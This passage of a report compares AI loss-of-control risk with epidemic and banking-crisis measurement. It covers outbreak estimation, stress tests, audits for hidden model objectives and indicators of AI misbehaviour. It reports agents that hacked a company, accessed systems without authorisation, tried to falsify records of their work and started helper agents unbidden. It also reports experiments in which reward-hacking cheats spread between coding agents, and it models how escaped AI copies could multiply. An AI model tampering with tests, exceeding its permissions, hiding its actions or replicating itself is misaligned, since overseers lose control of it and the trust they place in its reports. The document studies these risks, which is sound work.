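About 3,301 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people, and an infected person had about ten days to travel before doctors detected the illness. An infected person's chance of flying abroad in that time was therefore 3,301 ÷ 19 million × 10, or about 1 in 575, so three cases abroad implied roughly 1,700 in Wuhan. The published estimate was 1,723, with a 95% range of 427 to 4,471.

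The range is wide because the estimate rests on a count of only three. It also fell to 996 when the researchers assumed that the airport served only the city's 11 million people. But even the lowest figure in any of the ranges, 190, was more than four times the 44 cases confirmed worldwide. They had good evidence that the official count was much too low, even though they could not say how many cases Wuhan had.

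Their second report, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), estimated 4,000 cases in Wuhan by 18 January, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. Later records support this. *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024) draws on data that include 3,072 confirmed cases whose symptoms had begun by 19 January.

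Both Imperial estimates covered only people ill enough to need hospital care. Jijón's team estimated that about 63,400 people had caught the virus by around then, so the 4,000 would be far too low as a count of all infections.

The method worked because Thai and Japanese officials found their cases without relying on Wuhan's tests. Its accuracy still depended on infected people being as likely to travel as anyone else. If some had gone abroad for treatment, the estimate would have been too high.

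Sewage can provide a similar independent sample. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics* (Jin, Dickens and colleagues, 2024) modelled what would have happened if 20 major airports had tested the toilet waste from every arriving plane. The model multiplied together the probabilities that an infected person would fly, shed the virus, use the toilet on board and produce a positive test.

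The network would have had a 93% chance of finding the virus by 22 January 2020, the day before Wuhan's lockdown, but only a 0.9% chance by 30 December 2019. Doctors in Wuhan had already reported unexplained pneumonia by 30 December, so they would almost certainly have been faster than the network. The model assumes about 27,000 infections by 22 January, less than half of Jijón's estimate. With more infections, the network would have found the virus a few days sooner. It would also have needed a test that could detect a new virus.

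Faster data can be useful even when they are incomplete. In the simulation where cutting the delay from 14 days to two reduced cases by 80%, the government did not know what share of infections its tests caught, and did not need to because it responded to the trend. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* also simulated 400 epidemics that differed widely in how fast they spread. With fixed restrictions, infections peaked above 13,500 in 40% of them. When the government adjusted its restrictions every two weeks, infections stayed below 550 in all of them after the first two months. This assumes officials are willing to tighten the rules whenever cases rise.

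### How a bank stress test works

To run a stress test, regulators choose a scenario, such as a deep recession, and estimate what share of each kind of loan borrowers would fail to repay. Suppose a bank has $6 billion of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first:

| Type of loan | Amount ($ billion) | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mortgages | 40 | 8% | 3.2 |
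| Credit cards | 20 | 20% | 4.0 |
| Business loans | 40 | 6% | 2.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 9.6 |

If the bank earns $5 billion over the same period, it ends with 6 + 5 − 9.6 = $1.4 billion of equity. If regulators want it to have $3.6 billion left, its capital gap is $2.2 billion, and it has to raise that money now.

These loss rates are within the ranges that American regulators gave banks in early 2009. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) reports the results of that test:

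| | Result |
|---|---:|
| Banks tested | 19 |
| Their share of American banking assets | about two-thirds |
| Losses in the scenario, 2009 and 2010 | $600 billion |
| Share of loans lost | 9.1% |
| Banks that needed more capital | 10 |
| Their capital gap at the end of 2008 | $185 billion |
| Gap after asset sales, other capital measures and early 2009 earnings | $75 billion |

The scenario's loan loss rate was higher than in any two-year period of the 1930s, so it was hard to dismiss the test as too gentle. By November the ten banks had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009).

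Bernanke (2010), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that publishing the results, which some observers had warned would backfire, was an important reason for the test's success, because outside analysts could check each bank's figures. The government had also promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, though nearly all the banks could.

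Bernanke was judging the Federal Reserve's own work, and earlier rescues had already calmed the markets somewhat. But the promise of capital probably mattered a great deal. SVB had no such promise when it tried to raise money in 2023.

### Dexia and the wrong scenario

In July 2011 the European Banking Authority published the results of a stress test of 90 banks. A bank passed if its core capital stayed above 5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts assets considered safe at less than their full value. Eight banks failed, all of them relatively small, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2011).

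The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the stress test easily. FIRSTonline reported that its capital ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the bad scenario, and De Groen's *A closer look at Dexia* ranks it 12th of the 90 banks tested. Less than 12 weeks after passing, Dexia was close to collapse, and Belgium paid €4 billion to take over its Belgian business.

The test had not included a government default, although investors were already worried about several euro-area governments. Andrea Enria, the authority's chairman, admitted that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt (City AM, *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*). The European Commission replied, correctly, that conditions had worsened since July (Agence Europe, *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia*, 2011), but a stress test is supposed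 to cover worsening conditions. The test also measured capital, while Dexia depended heavily on short-term borrowing that lenders could refuse to renew.

In a reverse stress test, analysts assume that the bank has failed and look for what could have caused it, so they don't have to choose a scenario first. Dexia had €17.0 billion of core capital at the end of 2010 and needed about €7.0 billion to stay above the 5% line. Analysts running a reverse test would have looked for what could cost Dexia €10 billion, and a fall in the value of government bonds would have been an obvious answer.

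The same method works for the simplified version of SVB, which had $200 billion of assets with an average wait of 3.8 years for payment, and $15 billion of equity. The rise in interest rates that wipes out the equity is:

**15 ÷ (200 × 3.8) ≈ 2 percentage points**

Managers would then have to judge how likely such a rise was, because a reverse test doesn't estimate probability. The test also depends on accurate accounts. Lehman's regulators could not have run a reliable one while Repo 105 hid up to $50 billion of the bank's debt.

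### What corresponds for AI

Each method depends on information that may not exist for AI:

| Method | What it needs | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for late reports, back-calculation | A known distribution of delays | Past delays in discovering AI incidents |
| Travellers, sewage | A sample that does not depend on the usual reporting | Random review of stored logs, public reports of incidents |
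| Stress test | Honest records and a suitable scenario | Audits of models with planted flaws |

There are too few known detection delays to correct for late discovery. The 2026 hacking incidents took between about a week and seven months to discover, and several of them shared a cause. An incident that takes two years to discover could not be among them yet, so the average known delay is probably shorter than the true average.

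Researchers can measure how often auditors find a known problem by planting one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim of exploiting errors in the automated systems that score models' answers. Three of the four teams asked to identify the aim succeeded. The team that failed could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data.

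Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent identified the aim 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If a model had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, a clean result from a single agent would lower that chance to about 9%, and a clean result from the pooled agents would lower it to about 6%. Newer agents may well do better.

These rates apply to one planted aim, and the human teams knew there was something to find. A flaw that arises by accident could be harder or easier to recognise. HIV researchers could eventually test stored blood to count the infections they had missed. No comparable test can show whether a model has a hidden aim, so nobody knows what share of unplanted flaws an audit catches, and that share is the most important missing requirement.

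Random review of stored logs could show how much a search has missed, but it is much better at measuring common problems than at finding rare ones. In Anthropic's search, the automated first pass set aside about 472 million records. If reviewers read 3,000 of these, chosen at random, and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the 472 million contained one. That could still mean up to 472,000 records with incidents. To rule out more than 100 with the same confidence, they would have to read about 14 million and find nothing. AI reviewers could read that many, but somebody would first need to measure how often they miss an incident.

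Public reports of AI misbehaviour resemble the infected travellers detected abroad in January 2020, because people outside the AI companies find the cases. *Signals in the Noise* points to the Loss of Control Observatory, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project that collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted online. The Observatory has documented hundreds of cases of deception and other worrying behaviour.

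The Imperial researchers could use airline data to calculate the chance that a case would appear abroad, but the chance that a user will notice an AI incident and post it online is unknown. 500 public reports would imply 10,000 incidents if that chance is one in 20, and 500,000 if it is one in 1,000. Reports could also increase because more people use AI or take an interest in the subject.

The 14 experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* had most confidence in a different signal, network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most advanced models. Like aircraft sewage, this traffic passes through a small number of places whether or not anybody reports a problem. But the cloud companies hold most of the useful data, and an agent running entirely on its owner's computers would not appear in it. When the paper came out in June 2026, nobody had tested its methods on a confirmed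 loss of control. The paper concludes that public information alone cannot detect one in real time or with high confidence.

Graded warnings are meant to turn such evidence into a decision. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, propose a scale from 0 to 5 based on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. At level 1, people have seen these only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 includes widespread incidents in ordinary use, three or more indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally broken down.

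The paper does not say which level applied when it was published in February, and the incidents since then show how hard that is to decide. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face, which suggests level 1. But they also harmed a real company, gained unauthorized access and tried to alter records of their work, all of which are features of level 4.

The levels also rise only after people have observed something. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4, the systems involved may already be in wide use. A company that never searched its logs would have found none of the 2026 incidents and could have kept reporting a low level.

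## Whether AI loss of control has a measurable growth rate

The reproduction number, R, is useful in an epidemic for four reasons:

1. It counts the thing people fear, which is infections.
2. It has a threshold at 1, between growth and decline.
3. Researchers can estimate it from data.
4. It shows how much people have to prevent, which is a share of 1 − 1/R of transmissions.

Applying epidemic arithmetic to AI requires a quantity that meets at least some of these standards. The five main candidates are the number of copies of a self-sustaining AI, the returns to AI research, the length of tasks that AI can complete, the spread of bad behaviour between AI agents, and the number of reported incidents.

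### Copies of a self-sustaining AI

The closest parallel to an infection would be an AI system that escapes its developer, pays for its own computers and uses them to start more copies of itself. R would be the average number of new copies that each copy starts before somebody shuts it down:

**R = days a copy survives ÷ days it takes to start another**

Suppose each copy of an escaped AI system can afford to start a new one every 20 days. If people find and shut down copies after 10 days on average, R, the average number of new copies each copy starts, is 0.5, and the escaped system leads to about one further copy before the outbreak ends. If shutdown takes 40 days, R is 2, and the number of copies doubles roughly every four weeks. People could stop that growth by finding copies twice as fast or by blocking half of the new ones.

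This candidate would meet every standard except the third, which it fails because there are no data. According to *Signals in the Noise*, an agent that escaped and gathered resources would need capabilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated, though the gap is closing quickly. Evaluators use closed environments to test parts of the process separately, such as obtaining computing power or setting up software on a new machine. Even if a model passed every test, its R would be unknown, because R also depends on how quickly people would find the copies.

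A few reports from ordinary use involve agents creating other agents. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes an agent that was allowed only to plan but reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. Another agent started a helper without asking because it had too much work. Neither report describes an agent that paid for itself or survived an attempt to remove it.

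Even a good estimate of R could mislead people about the danger, because a single copy with access to something important could do serious damage even if R were well below 1.

### AI that improves AI

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would produce still better software. But each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

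The parameter r, which is unrelated to the R of epidemics, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If the number of chips is fixed and research speed is proportional to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes six months:

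| r | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

When r is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty, so progress accelerates. With an r of 2, software in this simple model would become infinitely efficient in under 21 months. That is impossible, so some limit would have to slow progress before then.

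Eth and Davidson argue from past improvements in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, so r could be above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%, and describe both figures as guesses.

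The main objection is that research also needs computing power. Training a new system takes months, and testing many ideas requires computing-intensive experiments. A company with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips would have to split the same computing power among them. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient too. Such gains could ease the bottleneck, but the historical pattern does not show that they would do so fast enough. Past data cannot easily settle the question because computing power and research staff grew together.

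When r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly, whereas an outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. And r measures research progress, which could be fast whether or not people controlled the AI systems doing the research. Faster progress would leave less time to notice and fix problems, but how much that raised the risk would depend on the safeguards.

### The length of task that AI can complete

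METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

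METR's time horizon is the only one of the five candidates with an established doubling time, though that time has shortened. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024, a doubling every seven or eight months, and about tenfold a year since. The post forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but by November METR's figure still implied tenfold yearly growth.

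METR has also had to develop longer tasks as models improved, because most of the original ones took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The results may not apply to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

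*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a temperature scale does. A rise of one degree means the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. A higher capability score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it does not show how many times better. For example, a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable.

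### What a year's lag would mean

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the growth part of the lag formula shows how quickly a capability test goes out of date:

| Age of the information | Growth since then |
|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 1.8 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times |

Anthropic took about seven months to discover the fourth of its hacking incidents. The time horizon of the best models would nearly quadruple over such a delay. If a year-old test found a horizon of 27 hours, a regulator should expect current models to have a horizon of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

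The risk of losing control has not necessarily grown tenfold along with the time horizon. Suppose a dangerous action takes a skilled person an hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon could probably do it already, so a longer horizon would add little risk. If the action takes 100 hours, a tenfold longer horizon could matter a great deal, because the model would go from failing more than half the time to succeeding more than half the time. Even then, the risk would depend on whether the model attempted the action and whether anyone stopped it. A risk that was already above 10% could not grow tenfold, because it would exceed 100%.

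The calculation is better evidence about how quickly safety tests become outdated than about the risk of losing control of AI. A test from a year ago covered much less capable systems, so people should be cautious about applying its results to current ones.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output, so one agent's bad behaviour can influence the rest. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

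Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to work around the tests and to report any impossible task. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

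That gap may overstate the effect, because a more tempting problem would make both an agent and its neighbours more likely to cheat. The experiments that changed only what agents saw are better evidence. Adding a single accepted cheat to the shared record raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, an older model.

The rise from 11% to 30% is a doubling about every two rounds, but a round has no fixed length in days. Cheating also stopped when the networks moved to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat again later in the same conversation. This difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes, so the effect seems to last mainly as long as the agent can still see what happened.

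### A reproduction number for cheating

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, calculated something very similar to an epidemic's R. They arranged coding agents in a chain. Each agent saw several programs that had passed the previous agent's automated tests, then wrote its own. Some of the programs had passed only by tampering with the tests. When cheats are rare, the growth in their share from one agent to the next is:

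**R = k × θ ÷ u**

Here k is the number of programs each agent sees, θ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheat, and u is the chance that an agent's program passes when the agent has seen no cheats.

Suppose an agent sees five programs, has a 10% chance of copying a cheat if it sees one, and otherwise passes the tests 25% of the time. If 1% of the programs in circulation are cheats, the agent sees one about 5% of the time and cheats in 0.5% of its attempts. It hands on only the attempts that pass, which are about 25% of the total, so cheats make up about 2% of the programs it hands on. Their share has doubled, so R is 2. Cheating spreads less easily when the work is easier. If the agent could pass 80% of the time without cheating, R would be about 0.6 and the cheats would die out.

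Hu and colleagues estimated an R of 3.40 (95% range 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems it usually struggled with, when the cheats came with comments justifying them. Without the comments, R was below 1. It was also below 1 for the same model on the full set of problems, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chains, so the cheat could become more infectious as it spread.

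The researchers then tested the threshold by adding correct programs to the supply of candidates. They predicted that cheating would stop growing when correct programs made up about 53% of the supply. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and died out at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that the threshold is real, at least in this setup.

R also determines how strict a reviewer has to be. With an R of 3.40, a reviewer who checks every program before passing it on must accept cheats less than 29% as often as other programs. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the other programs must therefore accept fewer than about 26% of cheats. Given the uncertainty in R, the required ratio could be anywhere from 16% to 69%.

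Unlike in a simple epidemic, cheating can spread here even when R is below 1 if cheats are already common, because R describes what happens when they are rare. The agents that started the chains had also learned to cheat through special training. Most importantly, cheating on a programming test is not loss of control, because somebody could have switched these agents off at any time.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the feared outcome: agents persuading one another to adopt new goals. One agent in a group of six was instructed to spread an ideology. Gemini 3 Flash agents sometimes adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did not, but they did adopt the cause of whale welfare. A brief warning in the agents' instructions almost completely prevented the spread. The persuasive instructions were found through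 an automated search, so ideas that arise by chance would probably spread less well. The paper calls the risk "real but currently limited". It measured how many agents adopted each idea but did not estimate an R.

### Counts of reported incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looked for AI misbehaviour in posts on X. They collected 3.4 million posts and used AI models to identify 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase.

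To allow for growing interest in the subject, the researchers compared the incidents with related posts, which rose only 1.7-fold. Incidents per related post therefore rose about threefold, so extra discussion is less likely to explain the whole increase. The comparison does not correct for greater use of agents or for people posting better evidence.

The raw counts imply a doubling time of seven or eight weeks, and the adjusted counts about 11 weeks. At the faster rate, July would have had about 2,000 incidents. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded just over 300, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That was almost double the June figure but close to the figure for the month ending on 12 March, so the count hardly changed over four months if the methods stayed the same. Publicity about the hacking incidents in late July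 may also have encouraged people to report more.

The count treats minor and serious events equally. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored five out of nine, the minimum for inclusion, while only one scored eight and none scored nine. A rise in agents ignoring instructions about files could be a warning of something worse, but nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each serious loss of control.

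### An outcome with nothing to count

Loss of control might happen only once, when a single system defeats the people overseeing it, with no earlier cases from which to estimate a rate. The absence of such an event so far is also weak evidence that the rate is low. Three years without one would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average rate as high as one a year.

Loss of control might also happen gradually, as people hand over decisions. *Signals in the Noise* treats this as the more urgent possibility because it requires no new capabilities. An organisation installs an AI agent for a legitimate purpose, and the agent proves useful. Staff check its work less carefully, lose track of what it has done and give it authority they never meant to give. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, similarly describes how society could drift into a "state of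 vulnerability".

An organisation could measure part of this process by planting 100 errors in its AI agent's work each year and counting how many its staff catch. If they caught 80 in the first year and 40 in the second, the number missed would have tripled from 20 to 60. It could not triple again, because there are only 100 errors. The results would show how weak the checks had become, but nobody could use them to project a growth rate forward.

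Warning levels have a similar limitation. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology places the summer's hacking incidents at level 2 of its warning scale. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but the scale doesn't measure how much worse, so a rise from level 2 to level 4 can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

### The nearest candidate

The candidates compare with R as follows:

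| Candidate | Counts the thing feared | Threshold at 1 | Data | Shows how much to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining copies | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Returns to AI research | No | Only between slowing and accelerating | Some, but disputed | No |
| Time horizon | No | No | Good for software tasks | No |
| Behaviour spreading between agents | Only cheating so far | Yes | Laboratory experiments | Yes |
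| Reported incidents | Partly | No | Plentiful but biased | No |

Self-sustaining copies of an AI would be the closest parallel to an epidemic, if they existed. To estimate their reproduction number, R, investigators would need to know when each copy started, which copy started it and when it stopped. They would also need an independent way to estimate how many copies they had missed, such as cloud companies' records. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Companies could measure one part of R in advance, the time cloud providers take to find a copy, by running harmless programs that imitate escaped copies.

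Among the candidates with data, the spread of behaviour between agents comes nearest to having a measurable growth rate. Researchers would need to extend the work of Hu and colleagues from cheating on tests to more serious behaviour, such as ignoring an order to stop, and from laboratory chains to agents in ordinary use. They would also need logs of which agents read one another's messages and what each did next. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but to calculate R, investigators would also have to work out how many joined because of another agent's message and how many would have done the same alone.

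## Which features carry over to AI and which do not

Most people who compare AI with COVID-19 expect governments and companies to handle AI as badly as they handled the virus. They are not making a claim about growth rates. The technology executive Shumer (2026) opened the widely read essay *Something big is happening in AI* by telling readers to think back to February 2020, when only a few people were talking about a virus overseas. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, had made a more careful comparison six years earlier.

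### Krakovna and Shah on COVID-19

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) considers a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. It uses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so nearly everyone would notice that something had changed.

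Krakovna argued from the experience of COVID-19 that a slow AI takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. A slow takeoff should give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious. Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered the same advantages and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed the virus as no worse than flu.

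Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for an AI safety newsletter, thought the two situations were less alike. The pandemic brought problems with no recent precedent, such as disrupted supply chains, whereas Shah expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, and in a slow takeoff they would have years. Developers could also prevent dangerous AI systems from arising, whereas nobody can prevent every new disease. Shah conceded that AI might never produce an obvious crisis that makes institutions act quickly.

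Another reader responded to the point about new problems by listing failures on familiar ones, such as regulators holding up testing and governments waiting three weeks to lock down when simple arithmetic showed the need. Shah then accepted that unfamiliarity did not explain the failure, but stood by the other two arguments.

Krakovna replied that governments could have predicted the shortage of protective equipment. People can also make pandemics less likely by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety. Shah agreed, but did not think people could eliminate pandemics with current technology.

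Another objection was that a pandemic is more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly and it took careful analysis to show that it was worse than flu. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing a lot of visible work. Krakovna partly agreed, and suggested that the response during 2020 is most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 to a slow one. But Krakovna doubted that visible AI would lead people to agree about the danger. Even with a robot in every home, people might see no sign of the robots trying to take over the world, and dismiss the concern.

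After the Omicron variant appeared, Krakovna added that governments had generally responded to it faster than to the original virus. This is some evidence that institutions improve with practice, at least against a threat that resembles the last one.

### How much time there is

Shah's argument about time assumed a slow takeoff, and Christiano now thinks there may be very little time. He helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that the odds were roughly even if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published days later, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

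Christiano also said that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things started going wrong. Slowing down would be risky too, because AI companies have weak security and somebody could steal an unreleased model or the methods for building it. These probabilities are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. If they are roughly right, institutions could have months to respond instead of the years Shah expected.

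In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think people and organisations will change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They doubt that AI can yet do open-ended AI research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests. They want institutions to reform, and call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

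Krakovna sees slow institutions as a danger because they respond late. Kapoor and colleagues argue that slow institutions also delay AI's effects, which leaves more time to respond. That delay should help most against a gradual loss of control, and much less if an AI system escaped from its developer. The models that broke into real companies' systems in 2026 were still being tested, so slow adoption by customers did not delay them.

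Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, similarly objects that COVID-19 spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation and purchasing decisions. Nobody had to buy the virus for it to spread, but its spread still depended heavily on institutions. American testing rules left cases undetected, and Chinese restrictions brought R far below 1.

### Whether a warning would help

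Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a clear warning will come. Their *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) argues that an AI system weak enough for people to stop may never do anything unmistakably alarming, and that a system powerful enough to take over would not give people a chance to respond.

People could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster caused by weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that they needed to build more powerful AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. Researchers still debate whether the virus came from a laboratory, and that possibility alone could have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, but it did not.

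Apollo 1 is an example of people learning from failure. A fire in the spacecraft killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually cannot trace the cause in the same way, and retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

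Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug. The response to the 2026 incidents was stronger, at least from the companies. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI paused training twice between July and late September, and that by then OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unrequested behaviour. Governments were mostly still debating and drafting.

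Warnings have sometimes led to lasting change. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, halted about 10% of the early internet in under a day. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) describes how this led to the first computer emergency response team. The response to the ozone hole also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to prepare before a warning comes, because governments already had a framework for negotiation when Farman's team published its findings.

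### Eight features compared

Each feature below is paired with the earlier case that shows it best. Writers on AI already discuss concealment, developers' incentives and the difficulty of reversing a loss of control, but the pairings are inferences, not published findings.

| Feature | Best case | Closest equivalent in AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known growth law | COVID-19 | Growth in the length of tasks AI can complete | No, because this does not measure loss of control |
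| Measured lag | HIV | Delays in finding the 2026 incidents | Weakly |
| Committed stock | Ozone hole | Released models, dependence on AI | Partly |
| Concealment by the thing itself | None (Lehman is nearest) | Models that falsify records or recognise tests | No, this is new |
| Incentives of those who know | Savings and loans | Developers who would lose by slowing down | Yes |
| Stored evidence | HIV | Logs of what models did | Yes, with gaps |
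| Ability to reverse | Ozone hole | Shutting a model down | Only while people still have control |
| Outside rescuer | Silicon Valley Bank | Cloud companies, governments | Only for limited incidents |

### Growth and lag

The lag formula needs a doubling time and a lag, and we have neither for loss of control. When *Signals in the Noise* came out, nobody had confirmed a real case, so there was no lag to measure. The delays in 2026 mostly show how long companies took to search their records. Early estimates for HIV were badly wrong, but researchers could correct them by following hundreds of infected men for years. They couldn't do the same for a loss of control that happened only once.

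So comparing AI now to COVID-19 in February 2020 doesn't help estimate how much is already hidden, but it can still be a reasonable warning about institutions.

Banks can fail suddenly because each depositor's decision depends on what the others will do. *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, applies Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly", to AI loss of control. The sudden part could happen in a similar way if companies gave AI more authority because their competitors had. Suppose each of 100 companies will let AI run its purchasing once more than half of the others have. Little changes while only 40 have done so, but if the number reaches 52, the rest soon follow. Anyone who expects this would need evidence that companies' decisions depend on one another so strongly.

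### Released models and long-lived gases

The closest published idea in AI to a committed stock is "accumulative" loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes it as threats and vulnerabilities building up until some trigger point.

Released models look like a more concrete example. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the copies, just as nobody can collect CFCs from the air. The weights can also outlast CFCs, which slowly break down, because a file survives for as long as somebody keeps a copy, and making more copies costs almost nothing.

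Unlike a CFC molecule, which destroys ozone on its own, a released model does nothing until somebody runs it, which takes computer chips and electricity. People can also reduce the harm an old model could do, for example by fixing the software weaknesses it can exploit. The developer's release is usually public, so there is often no detection lag. Releasing weights therefore makes the model permanently available, but how much harm follows depends on later decisions.

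Dependence on AI may be a better match for warming. A hospital might use AI to plan its operations for ten years, during which its experienced planners leave. Training replacements could take years, so the hospital might keep using the AI even after losing trust in it, because switching it off would immediately harm patients. As with warming, the difficulty builds up slowly and outlasts the decision to stop. The difference is that a hospital could avoid much of it cheaply by keeping a few planners in practice.

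### Concealment and incentives

None of the seven dangers hid itself in response to people looking for it. HIV caused no symptoms for years, but it did not change its behaviour when laboratories developed a blood test. At Lehman and in the CFC-11 factories, people hid the danger.

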